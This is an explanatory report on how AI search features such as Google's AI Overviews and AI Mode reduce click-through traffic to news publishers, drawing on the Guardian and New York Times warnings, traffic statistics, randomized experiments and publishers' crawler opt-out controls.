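# The Guardian and New York Times warning that AI search is cutting newspapers off from readers

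## What did the Guardian and New York Times executives say in Seoul?

In November 2026, Katharine Viner, editor-in-chief of the Guardian, and executives of the New York Times warned a journalism conference in Seoul that AI search threatens their newspapers' connection to readers. AI search means any service that writes an answer to a query using web pages. It includes AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its ordinary results; AI Mode, Google's conversational search; and chatbots that search the web. The warning concerned answers that summarize newspapers' reporting in a few lines and leave people no reason to open a newspaper's site.

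The organiser, the exact date, the names of the New York Times executives and the speakers' exact words remain unconfirmed. Leaders of both papers made arguments about AI on other occasions in 2026, which are better documented. Those occasions help explain the warning, but they are not evidence of what the speakers said in Seoul.

Both newspapers rely largely on money from readers. The British Guardian keeps its journalism free to read online and asks for voluntary contributions. The New York Times sells subscriptions and had more than 11 million digital subscribers, according to GXpress' *Sulzberger, Viner confirmed for Marseille Congress*. Any site that depends on advertising loses a little income when a reader doesn't visit, but these two papers also lose a chance to win a supporter or subscriber.

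### From a search to a reader

In a Korean blog post titled *구글 AI 검색이 답을 주면, 언론은 무엇으로 사나* ("If Google's AI search gives the answers, what does the press live on?"), Lee (2026) gives the example of someone in Seoul who asks Google "what happened in the National Assembly today?" A few years ago, that person would have seen a list of headlines and opened one. Now a short summary comes first, and Lee writes that most people stop there, though how many do still needs to be measured. The newspaper whose reporters went to the parliament, asked questions and checked the answers then gets neither a visitor nor any advertising income from the search.

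A zero-click search is one that ends without the user opening any of the sites in the results. Such searches existed before AI summaries. Google has for years shown the weather, football scores and currency conversions directly on the results page, and few people minded. With AI, the results page can also answer the kinds of questions people used to turn to a newspaper for.

If the person does click a headline, the newspaper counts the visit as referral traffic, meaning a visit that comes through a link on another service, such as a search engine or a social network. A direct relationship is contact that the publisher controls itself, through its own site, app, newsletters or reader accounts. The Guardian has a direct relationship with someone who opens its app every morning, but not yet with someone who reaches one of its articles from Google and then leaves.

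This complicates the warning a little, because a search company already stood between newspapers and the readers who arrived from Google. Some of those readers would come back, sign up for a newsletter and eventually pay. AI search threatens this supply of new readers but does not directly affect people who already use the app.

Newspapers came to depend on that supply of readers because the web split their product into separate articles. A print reader bought the whole paper, but online every article has its own address, and readers need a way to find the one they want. Search engines provided this. Their crawlers, programs that fetch web pages, copied articles into an index, and the engine ranked them against whatever a user typed. Google opened a dedicated news service in 2002. Publishers hired specialists in search engine optimisation (SEO), which means writing and arranging pages so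 that they rank high in the results. In the mid-2010s Facebook rivalled search as a source of visits, until it cut back the news in its feed and publishers leaned on Google again. Search engines and newspapers had a rough exchange that suited both, in which the search engines copied pages without paying and the newspapers got readers in return.

### The warnings before Seoul

By November, publishers had been voicing the same worry for months. The World News Media Congress, a gathering of publishers organised by the trade association WAN-IFRA, met in Marseille from 1 to 3 June. The Audiencers' recap, *Inside WAN-IFRA Marseille 2026*, says the question of what AI means for the value and future of journalism dominated the dozen sessions its team attended. Its advice to publishers includes rethinking "traffic" as a measure and tracking, alongside reach, how much of their content AI cannot easily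 copy or summarise.

Viner spoke in Marseille too, in a conversation with Phil Chetwynd, global news director of the news agency AFP. Days later, according to GXpress' *Guardian's 'choice over transaction' a ten-year talking point* (2026), people were still discussing her remarks about the Guardian's decision to ask readers for donations instead of putting up a paywall. She also said that digital reader revenue had risen 17% in a year, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Viner says Guardian has seen decade of booming foreign and reader revenue*. That growth is evidence against reading the Seoul warning to mean that the Guardian is already going under.

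Later the same month, on 22 June, the technology site ZDNet Korea published a column by 김 (2026), *'AI 검색' 시대 생존법…USA투데이의 '월드컵 보도'*. It described a "zero-click" fear among publishers, especially in English-speaking countries, that began when Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024.

Reuters Institute's *Five takeaways from the Future of Media Technology Conference* describes how speakers at the September conference in London were trying to reach audiences while traffic declined and individual news creators competed for attention. The institute is a centre for research on journalism at the University of Oxford. A month later, it published *Life after SEO*, with advice from experts at the Guardian, the American news site Axios and The Athletic, a sports publication that the New York Times owns. They said that when people get answers from a search without clicking through to a site, publishers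 should build their brand's authority rather than chase traffic.

The Guardian's American edition has since created a job that deals with this problem. Louise Bokkenheuser, its first senior editor of talent partnerships, is looking for new ways to help people discover the Guardian online. She called the rise of AI "an existential problem" for journalism in a 30 November interview, *Meet the first-ever senior editor of talent partnerships at The Guardian U.S.* (Scire, 2026).

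Some of these people want to fight the AI companies, and others want to depend on them less. A newspaper can sensibly do both. But the two aims suggest different conclusions about how much harm AI search does, because a paper that can easily reach readers in other ways will suffer less lasting damage.

### Sulzberger's case against the AI companies

In Marseille, A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of the New York Times and chairman of the company that owns it, made the fullest case for fighting. He has spent much of his career on the paper's direct relationship with readers. He wrote its 2014 Innovation Report, and GXpress credits him with helping to build its digital subscriptions from 800,000 then. His company sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, so his speech is best read as advocacy.

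His argument starts with taking: AI companies use journalism without paying for it. From what they take they build products that can stand in for the original. Those substitutes then draw away the audience, and with it the revenue that paid for the reporting. He told his fellow publishers that they had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in response, a line that appears in Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news…*

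The argument depends mainly on AI search replacing visits to newspapers. Unpaid copying cannot be the whole complaint, because search engines had copied newspapers' pages for two decades and most publishers were glad of it as long as readers came. An AI model that had learned from news articles but never answered questions about the news would not take many readers away. The old exchange fails only if AI search keeps the readers that search engines sent on to newspapers. Whether it does is a factual question, and publishers' sense of grievance is not evidence either way.

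Another objection is one of principle, since copyright protects the way a journalist has written something but not the facts in it, and newspapers have always rewritten one another's scoops. An AI summary that reports in new words what happened in parliament might seem to do the same. The publishers' best reply is probably about scale. A rival paper that rewrites a scoop takes some of the readers for one story and has its own reporters to pay, whereas an AI search service can do it for every story from every paper within minutes and employs no reporters. That is a good reason to worry about who will pay for reporting, but it does not by itself show that the law supports the publishers.

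At the opening ceremony, Sulzberger also urged publishers to defend their intellectual property, lobby legislators and form coalitions with other creative industries, The Media Leader reported. He said they should scrutinise licensing deals, under which AI companies pay to use their journalism, and check that the price is close to fair value. "Study how our colleagues in music managed their Napster moment," he said. Millions of people used Napster, a file-sharing service launched in 1999, to copy songs for free. Record companies sued it out of business and later licensed their catalogues to download shops and streaming services.

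The comparison with Napster may be too encouraging for publishers. People who downloaded a song wanted that particular recording, but people who ask what happened in parliament today may not care whose account they get. If one newspaper withholds its reporting, an AI service can often answer from another's, so a single publisher has much less bargaining power than a record company had. This makes Sulzberger's call for coalitions more convincing than the comparison with music.

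### Three claims inside the warning

The Seoul warning contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The simplest claim is that visits are falling, but it matters which visits are counted. A newspaper can lose referral traffic from search while its total audience holds steady because more people are opening its app, and the total can fall for reasons unrelated to search. The starting date also matters, because a comparison that begins in the month of a big election starts from a peak in traffic.

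It is harder to show that AI is the cause. People may be reading less news, or getting it from video and social media. Google also changes its rankings from time to time, which can cut a site's visits even when no AI answer appears. A fall in visits after May 2024 could therefore have the cause the publishers describe or one of several others. To distinguish between them, researchers need to compare similar searches, or similar people, with and without the AI answer.

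The last claim is that losing contact with readers does harm beyond the loss of money. Even if AI companies paid every newspaper exactly what the missing visits would have earned, the newspaper would not know who had read its work, and could not easily reach them with a correction or the next story. Readers might not know which newspaper had done the reporting, or that any had. Viner has long seen journalism as more than a supply of facts. In her Guardian essay *How to survive the information crisis*, she wrote that technology is pulling people apart and that journalism, at its best, can bring them together again. If she is right, a summary could get every fact correct and still not bring people together in that way.

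The Guardian's contact with readers is hard to separate from its income, since people seldom give money to a newspaper they never read. Still, the distinction matters in deciding what would count as a remedy. A fair price for the journalism would address much of Sulzberger's complaint in Marseille, but it would not by itself bring readers back to the site.

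## How does an AI answer take the place of a visit to a news site?

Suppose again that someone in Seoul asks Google "what happened in the National Assembly today?", and that a newspaper reporter who sat in the chamber has already published an article about it. The newspaper does its work early, but several steps follow before the searcher has read enough, and any reward for the newspaper comes only at the end.

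### From article to answer

First, the newspaper lets Google's crawler copy the article into the search index in exchange for the chance to appear in search results, as newspapers did before AI search. AI Overviews and AI Mode use the same index. Google explains in its current guide for website owners that a page can appear in these features only if Google has indexed it and could show it in ordinary results with a snippet, the lines of preview text below a headline.

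Google's language model turns a question into several related searches and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. A question about parliament might lead to searches for the day's votes, the bills at stake and the party leaders' reactions. Newspapers supply nothing at this stage, but the extra searches give their articles more chances to appear, and also more competitors. "You're up against hundreds of other websites," said Ed Hyatt, who directs search optimisation for the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, in Guaglione's *How The Wall Street Journal is strategizing for 'Google zero'* (2025).

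Google's ranking systems then find pages for each search, and the model writes an answer from the information in them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding, because the model uses the retrieved text as well as what it learned in training. At this stage the newspaper has supplied facts it paid a reporter to find out, such as who voted which way and what the minister said, but it has still received nothing in return.

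The first thing a newspaper gets in return when an AI answer uses its reporting is a link. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. Every one linked to at least one source, and the median was eight, so a newspaper may share credit with seven other sites for an answer based mostly on its own reporting. Nearly 30% of the domains that Google cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. This is probably due in part to fan-out, in which Google finds pages through related searches that the user never typed. A small newspaper that seldom ranks high may therefore get a link in the summary even when the top-ranked newspaper does not.

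The searcher can now stop, ask something else or click, and only a click produces a visit. If the searcher stops, the newspaper gets only an impression, a record that its link appeared on someone's screen. At first Google gave publishers little more than that. Its report on AI features contained no data on clicks or search terms when it opened to all sites at the end of August 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). In its guide, Google now advises publishers to look at their click-through rate (the share of displayed links that lead to a click) and at how often AI answers on a topic link to their site. A newspaper can learn how often its link appeared without bringing a visit, but not who saw it.

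### The same question in four places

Ordinary search results show a list of headlines with snippets, and the searcher has to open an article to find out much more. Sometimes a headline such as "Assembly passes budget" is enough, so these results never guaranteed a visit.

An AI Overview puts a summary above the list of results, so the searcher already knows the outcome and has reason to click only to get more detail, read the full quotations or check the summary. Checking is worthwhile, since Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in the summaries. Google has tried to make its links more tempting. In May it announced more links next to the sentences they support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* reports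 that Google has also placed a more visible row of original reporting beneath the summary. Another feature, Preferred Sources, lets people choose the sites they want to see more prominently. That should help a newspaper reach people who already like it, but do much less to bring it new readers.

AI Mode replaces the list of headlines with an answer that has links in and around it. The searcher can then ask a follow-up question, such as "How did my representative vote?" A question like that used to be a reason to open the article, but AI Mode answers it too, so the newspaper can lose a visit at both the first question and the follow-up.

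A chatbot that searches the web, such as ChatGPT, works much like AI Mode, but the person using it hasn't gone to a search engine. Links appear in or below the answer. Someone who has already found an article can also give the chatbot its address and ask for the main points instead of reading it on the newspaper's site.

Google said in June 2026, in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode over one billion. In Xu and colleagues' sample, only 13.7% of searches produced an AI Overview, although the share rose to 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. The Seoul example is a question, but it is about politics, where the share was just 7.5%. The researchers give no figure for political questions, and they searched only from the United States, so an AI Overview above the day's parliamentary news is plausible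 but far from certain. In AI Mode or a chatbot, the searcher gets an AI answer by default.

### Training is a different use

Publishers' complaints often don't distinguish between two uses of their articles. In training, a company feeds a model enormous amounts of text, and each passage slightly changes the model's internal settings. This happens well before anyone asks a question, so a model that finished training in the spring contains no information about what parliament did this afternoon. In retrieval, the service looks up an article because someone has just asked about its subject. The answer replaces a visit to the news site if that person would otherwise have opened the article.

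A chatbot can explain older material, such as how a bill becomes law, from its training alone, and someone who gets that explanation may no longer need a newspaper's explainer. The newspaper may lose a visit this way too, but the loss can't be traced to a particular article, link or impression.

A newspaper cannot win back visits just by refusing to let AI companies train on its articles, which limits the value of the year's most widely backed new control. On 30 October, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour a single instruction that refuses training to all participating companies, according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026). Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification, and Anthropic had begun adding support for it by 10 November. Google and Microsoft plan to start in early 2027. The instruction does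 not cover retrieval, so an AI service could obey it and still answer a reader's question from an article published the same day.

The companies will also interpret the shared instruction differently. According to Sasson's *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026), Google will treat it as blocking Google-Extended, its existing training control, which also keeps a site's content out of live answers in the Gemini app. Microsoft will offer a separate preference for retrieval, but will allow it unless a site refuses. In Abu-Fadel's *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (2026), Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites, called the shared instruction "window dressing". He pointed out that the companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers.

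### What a publisher can refuse

Most of these controls are set in robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists what crawlers may fetch. Google's newest control is a setting in Search Console, its dashboard for website owners. The table is based on Google's *Search generative AI control* and OpenAI's crawler documentation.

| Control | What refusing it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Googlebot (robots.txt) | Google's crawling for ordinary results and AI answers alike | Little of value to a publisher |
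| Google-Extended (robots.txt) | Training of Gemini models; live use in the Gemini app | Ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Search generative AI control (Search Console) | Links and content in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Ordinary results; training |
| GPTBot (robots.txt) | Training of OpenAI's models | ChatGPT search |
| OAI-SearchBot (robots.txt) | Use in ChatGPT's search answers | Plain navigational links; training |
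| ChatGPT-User (robots.txt) | Perhaps nothing | Page visits that a user's request sets off |

Until this year, publishers could not keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without weakening their ordinary search results. Googlebot collects pages for both, so a newspaper that blocked it would have disappeared from both, or at best been listed as a bare address. Google justified this in *AI features and your website* by calling AI "integral to how Search functions". A publisher could instead forbid snippets, which kept a page out of AI answers but also removed the preview text that helps persuade people to click on the ordinary result.

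The Search Console setting removed that dilemma. Google began testing it with some British sites in June, while it was dealing with the UK's competition regulator, and had opened it to all sites worldwide by 31 August. Google says opting out does not affect a site's rank in ordinary results.

Opting out of Google's AI answers still may not bring readers back to a newspaper's site. Google warns that material from other sites will remain in the answers and "may appear similar to yours". The newspaper loses its link in the summary and may gain nothing if its rivals have the same story. Opting out is more useful for work that nobody else has, and Google lets owners do it for one part of a site. For example, a newspaper could withdraw its investigations and leave its recipes in.

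OpenAI gives publishers a cleaner choice between training and search, but that choice may not cover ChatGPT-User, the agent that opens a page when a user's request calls for it. This is the closest thing to a substitute for the user's own visit. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" because a person started the request. PPC Land reported that OpenAI had previously listed ChatGPT-User among the agents that followed those rules, and removed that language in December 2025. OpenAI has a point, since an ordinary browser doesn't consult robots.txt either when someone types in an address. But a person using a browser sees the newspaper's name, advertisements and appeal for support, which a chatbot's summary usually replaces with a link.

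A robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore. Abu-Fadel cites data from ScalePost, a firm that tracked more than 50 publisher sites. Over 30 days, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to these sites, 0.15% of them for robots.txt. That works out at up to 1,000 requests for the file per site per day, which is enough for crawlers to learn the rules, but the figure doesn't show whether they obeyed them. To enforce its rules, a publisher has to block crawlers on its own network, and even that may not catch a crawler that disguises itself.

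### Which journalism is easiest to replace?

The best available evidence covers where Google places AI answers, which is only a rough guide to whether those answers satisfy people. In Xu and colleagues' sample, AI Overviews appeared for 84% of searches beginning with "how" and 73% of those beginning with "why", but 48% of those beginning with "who". They appeared for 40% of science searches and 10% of sport searches. Explainers look the most likely to be replaced by AI answers. Many newspapers publish similar ones, and they stay accurate long enough for an AI service to draw on them.

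Google urges publishers to avoid "commodity" content, such as a list of tips for first-time homebuyers, and to offer first-hand experience or expertise. Following this advice may earn a publisher a link in an AI answer, but readers may not click it.

An AI answer can also easily replace a visit to check a simple fact or a score, despite the low figure for sport, but news sites had lost many of those visits before AI Overviews arrived. The low figure for politics may instead reflect Google's stated practice of holding AI Overviews back on sensitive and fast-changing subjects. Google doesn't publish its criteria and could relax them at any time.

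Live coverage can reach readers before an AI answer does, because Google takes from three or four hours to about half a day to produce an AI Overview of breaking news, 김 writes. USA Today takes advantage of that delay. Its editors use AI to prepare the skeleton of an article in advance, with background, links and photographs, then add a headline and a few sentences when the news breaks. They did this when the skier Lindsey Vonn crashed at the 2026 Winter Olympics. The paper recorded 91 million page views during the Games, 82% more than four years earlier.

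It is hard to know how much of that increase came from the method. The previous Winter Games were in Beijing, where many events took place while Americans were asleep, and we have no similar newspaper that worked in the usual way to compare with. The head start may also be short. Xu and colleagues saw brief spikes in AI Overviews around major public events, including the Oscars and the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission. If Google gets faster, USA Today will lose much of its advantage, though a summary of an unfinished match will still go out of date in minutes.

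An investigation is hard to produce, but its main finding may fit in one sentence, such as "The minister owned shares in the company". An AI service can take that finding from any rival paper that repeats it. The summary leaves out most of the proof, so readers who doubt the finding, or want to know how the reporters got it, still have a reason to click. Similarly, a list of the main arguments about a bill may be enough for some readers of opinion pieces, though anyone who wants a particular columnist still has to read the column.

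For investigations and opinion, this argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement. USA Today made a related bet at this summer's World Cup, putting reporters in all 16 host cities and having experienced journalists write about subjects such as the evolution of football tactics. The audience figures 김 reports are for the Winter Olympics, and they do not separate that kind of work from fast news.

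## How much search traffic have publishers lost, and how much of the loss is due to AI?

News sites got about a third less traffic from Google in late 2025 than a year earlier, according to the most widely quoted figures. AI answers caused part of that fall. Two experiments from 2026 indicate roughly how much AI summaries reduce clicks, and the effect looks too small to explain the whole drop.

### How far has traffic fallen?

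Traffic to news sites from Google's unpaid search results fell by 33% worldwide and by 38% in the United States between November 2024 and November 2025, according to Stan Ventures, a search marketing agency. The figures come from Chartbeat, whose software counts page views on its clients' websites, and the Reuters Institute published them. They cover more than 2,500 news sites, according to SEO Day's *Referral traffic drops* (2026). Publishers surveyed by the institute expected a further fall of 43% over three years. Some companies are already planning for a larger fall. Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and The New Yorker, expects that in a couple of years search will not be "a meaningful driver of our traffic", according to MediaPost's *AI Becomes 'Death Blow' To Google Search, Conde Nast CEO Says*.

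The American presidential election in November 2024 may have inflated the American fall in this comparison, but it explains little of the worldwide fall. Chartbeat's figures for December 2024 to December 2025, in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), are almost the same, with page views from Google Search down 34%.

Page views from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, fell by 15% over the same year. People scrolling through Discover haven't asked a question, so AI answers probably didn't cause most of that loss. AI may still have contributed to it. Digiday reported that the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, says AI summaries have spread to Discover.

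Small publishers lost the most. Search referrals to some sites with fewer than 10,000 page views a day fell by up to 60% in two years.

The best figures for the biggest sites come from Similarweb, which estimates visits to websites. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, used them to compare July 2026 with July in each of the three previous years. In the table, "all visits" includes visits by people who typed in the site's address, opened a newsletter or followed a link on social media. "Search visits" are only those that came from unpaid search results.

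| US news sites | Measure | Since July 2025 | Since July 2024 | Since July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten biggest | All visits | −15% | −32% | −18% |
| Ten biggest | Search visits | −16% | −31% | −11% |
| 11th to 20th | All visits | −14% | −36% | −20% |
| 11th to 20th | Search visits | −17% | −46% | −15% |

Search visits to these large sites fell about half as much in a year as the page views from search that Chartbeat measured. The two companies covered different months, and one visit can include several page views. But the gap also fits Chartbeat's finding that small publishers did worse.

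The size of the drop depends heavily on the starting year. Combined visits to the 50 biggest sites rose by 23% in the year to July 2024, to 4.9 billion, and then fell by 37%, to 3.1 billion, by July 2026. But July 2024 was an extraordinary month, in which a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign. Measured from July 2023, the drop is about 22%. That figure may be too low, because Tobitt picked the sites by their size in July 2026, which leaves out any that had shrunk too much to make the list.

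Most big news sites are still losing visits, though a few more of them grow in some months than in others. Only six of the top 50 grew in the year to July 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *News site traffic is shrinking*, and 11 grew in the year to February 2026, according to Media Confidential's *February's Top 50 U.S. News Websites Are* (2026). A few of the falls can't have much to do with AI. ABC News had 64% fewer visits in February 2026 than a year earlier, but also 65% fewer than in January. A fall that sudden is more likely to come from a change to the site, or to how Similarweb counts its visits, than from the gradual spread of AI answers.

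### The Guardian and the New York Times

The New York Times had 406.3 million visits in July 2026, almost the same as three years earlier, though its traffic rose and fell in between. Search Engine Land reported 462 million visits in July 2025, down 7% from a year earlier. If these figures are comparable, the paper lost about 12% of its visits in the latest year and about 18% since July 2024. They may not be fully comparable, because Similarweb sometimes changes its methods, as it has for the BBC, according to Brooker (2026), in *World's biggest news websites ranking*.

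The Guardian had 71.8 million visits in the US in July 2026, 14% more than in July 2023. Its search visits rose 7% over the same period, to 25.7 million, but were lower than in 2024 or 2025. The Guardian has more than doubled its American staff since it began investing heavily in the US in about 2022. Without the extra staff, it might have lost visits, so AI search may still have harmed it despite the three-year growth.

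The Guardian and the New York Times are doing better than most of their rivals. CNN's search visits, for example, fell by 61% in two years. Similarweb's counts cover only websites, so a loyal reader who moves from the Guardian's site to its app looks like a loss, even though that reader's relationship with the paper may have become stronger.

AI services send very few readers in return. They supplied 0.2% of the New York Times' visits in July 2026, or roughly 800,000, and an average of 0.4% across the 50 biggest sites. The highest share was 1.7%, at Reuters.

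### What people do when a summary appears

Researchers can't tell from falling traffic alone what effect AI has had, so they have looked at what people do on the results page. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation. Pew first published the results in July 2025. Participants installed software that recorded the pages they visited in March 2025, including results pages for 68,879 distinct queries.

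About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with one of these summaries and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

Chapekis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot show that the summaries caused the difference. Google decides which searches get a summary, and it tends to pick questions that a paragraph can answer. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg may be unlikely to open a website even without an AI answer. After the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of each query and for each person's habits, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared. But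 two questions of the same length can differ greatly in how much the person wants to read.

The researchers also didn't have the results pages as people originally saw them, so they repeated the searches on 10 and 11 April. Google could have added or removed a summary in the meantime, which would put some searches in the wrong group and probably make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it was.

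Suppose summaries cause the whole difference between Pew's click rates, and 400 out of 1,000 searches show a summary. Then 32 of those 400 searches (8%) would lead to a click, as would 90 of the other 600 (15%). The total of 122 is about 19% lower than the 150 expected without summaries. Clicks on links inside the summaries would add four more and reduce the fall to 16%.

The estimated fall in clicks depends heavily on how often AI summaries appear. If they appear on 18% of searches, as Pew found, clicks would fall by about 8%. At the 13.7% Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, clicks would fall by about 6%. For clicks to fall by 33%, summaries would have to go from appearing on no searches to appearing on about 71%. Pew's rates also cover searches of every kind, and people looking for news may behave differently.

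### Two experiments

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University ran a randomized experiment to isolate the effect of AI Overviews. Their browser extension hid the summaries from some participants and left Google unchanged for others. Because participants were assigned at random, neither group should have had more people with easy questions.

When a summary appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% and zero-click searches rose by 34.5%, according to PPC Land. Clicks on ads didn't change. Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket, a publication on economics and competition, that summaries at the top of the page seemed to drive the effect.

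Summaries appeared on about 41% of searches in the experiment, according to *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, a marketing company's article. If those searches would otherwise have led to as many clicks per search as the rest, a 39.8% loss on them means about 16% fewer clicks overall. That is close to the 19% in the worked example, and this time there is good reason to think the summaries caused the loss.

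The experiment covered only people using Chrome on computers, although many people read news on phones, where a summary can fill the whole screen. It had 1,065 participants. The trial's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, set a target of 1,500 and limited participation to people who had made at least 10 Google searches in the previous 20 days. The experiment lasted only two weeks, so it can't show whether people gradually learn to trust the summaries or to scroll past them.

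Even so, publishers had lacked evidence of this kind. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the American judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to give them a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products. He noted that the court had heard no testimony "from a single publisher". Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the experiment came too late for that case but in time for competition authorities in Europe, Britain, Brazil and India.

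The second experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University, included AI Mode. They recruited 1,100 people, who used Google in their everyday browsing. Some had a version without AI Overviews or AI Mode, and others had only AI Mode. The researchers compared both versions with ordinary Google. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis later.

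Removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to a click on an outside site by 8.8 percentage points, and AI Mode alone cut it by 18.8 points, according to Lazuk (2026) in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. News sites, Reddit and Wikipedia were among those that lost clicks in AI Mode.

A fall of 18.8 percentage points is much larger than a fall of 18.8%. How much larger depends on how often people clicked to begin with. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that 31.1% of Google queries in American desktop data led to a visit to another site. If the participants in the experiment started at about that rate, ordinary Google's AI features were reducing clicks to websites by about 22%, and a switch to AI Mode alone would reduce the remaining clicks by another 60%. The real starting rate may have been quite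 different, so these percentages are only illustrations.

The AI Mode result is best read as a warning about what Google might do, because hardly anyone uses AI Mode alone today. According to Dobler (2026), in *Studie*, participants had it for just one week, and some didn't like it. Participants' use of other search engines rose by 11.2 percentage points, so publishers may have regained a few of the lost clicks through Bing or DuckDuckGo. If Google made AI Mode the default for everyone, some people would also switch search engines, but many would probably stay and get used to it.

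Studies of single websites suggest that the harm depends on what a site offers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used Wikipedia's public records of visits from search engines and found that AI Overviews reduced those visits. Xu and colleagues cite a fall of about 15% for the English edition. Reddit did better. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compared its ordinary forums with its adult ones, which Google's AI answers exclude, and found that AI Overviews gave an extra lift to forums where people share personal experience. After AI Mode arrived, that extra lift shrank on one measure and vanished on the other. Both results are relevant to newspapers, which have some pages that resemble an encyclopedia and others that depend on a particular person's voice.

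### Google's reply

Google denies that its AI features have caused a large fall in traffic. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, made the company's main case in August 2025 in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). She wrote that total clicks from unpaid results had been "relatively stable year-over-year", that people were searching more than ever, and that websites were getting higher-quality clicks, meaning that people were less likely to go straight back to the results.

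The company had already rejected Pew's study, telling Search Engine Roundtable that it used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". It had also told The Economist that it had seen no "dramatic decline" in clicks to other sites, but wouldn't share its data, according to 9to5Google. Reid has since developed the argument about quality, saying that many of the lost visits were quick lookups by people who wanted one fact and would have left at once. The blogger Jamie McKaye calls this "the bounce-click defence".

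Google's claim that clicks are stable could be true even if newspapers have lost a lot of traffic. Its total covers the whole web, so forums or shops could have gained the clicks that newspapers lost. An increase in searches could also offset a fall in the share that lead to a click. If people made 25% more searches and the share that led to a click fell by 20%, the number of searches with a click would stay the same. A newspaper would still lose traffic if the extra searches were for topics it doesn't cover.

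But the experiments provide little evidence that AI makes up for lost clicks by encouraging people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no effect on how often people searched. In the other experiment, people with only AI Mode had fewer but longer search sessions, and they didn't make more searches per session. Google's account also conflicts with Similarweb's estimate that worldwide search traffic to more than 100 million web domains fell by about 15% in the year to June 2025.

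Agarwal and Sen also tested the claim about quality. If summaries mostly removed hasty visits, the remaining visits should have been longer and more engaged on average. But Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reports no measurable difference in time spent on the site, how often people left after one page or how often they returned to search. With about 1,000 participants, the researchers could have missed a small difference, but not one large enough for Google's defence to hold.

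Other measures of clicking give conflicting results. Up to 68% of American Google searches ended without a click to an outside site in the first four months of 2026, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. The 2024 figure was 58.5%, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*. If the two figures are comparable, the share of searches that led to an outside site fell by up to 23%.

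On the other hand, the marketing software company Semrush found that the share of searches with AI Overviews that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, as AdExchanger reported. People may be getting used to the summaries and clicking past them. Or Google may have begun showing summaries on more searches where people were always going to click, such as searches for a product they meant to buy, which would lower the rate without any change in how people behave.

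Google could clear up much of this, but it has released only some of the relevant data. It hasn't published the click totals behind Reid's post, and newspapers can't use Search Console's report on AI answers to work out how many people would have visited their sites without those answers.

Outsiders have tried to measure AI's effect on search traffic with small tests. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports that, in data from ten sites, people clicked on links in AI Overviews and AI Mode less than half as often as on links in ordinary results. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes another site that opted out of Google's AI features to see what it would lose. The site estimated that these features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google, though its ordinary listings may have gained a little after it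 opted out.

The 21% supports Google's case, because it suggests that links in AI answers can be worth having. But the AI answers stayed in place without that site's pages, so the test can't show how much traffic the site would get if there were no AI answers, which is the comparison publishers care about.

### What else could have cut the traffic?

Changes in Google's rankings could also explain lost traffic, and the Professional Publishers Association tried to rule them out in evidence to the UK's competition regulator. It said that click-through rates for many of its members' brands had fallen by 10 to 25% in a year even where their rankings were stable. The association was lobbying for action against Google and had reason to pick striking cases, but its range is consistent with the 16% that the first experiment implies.

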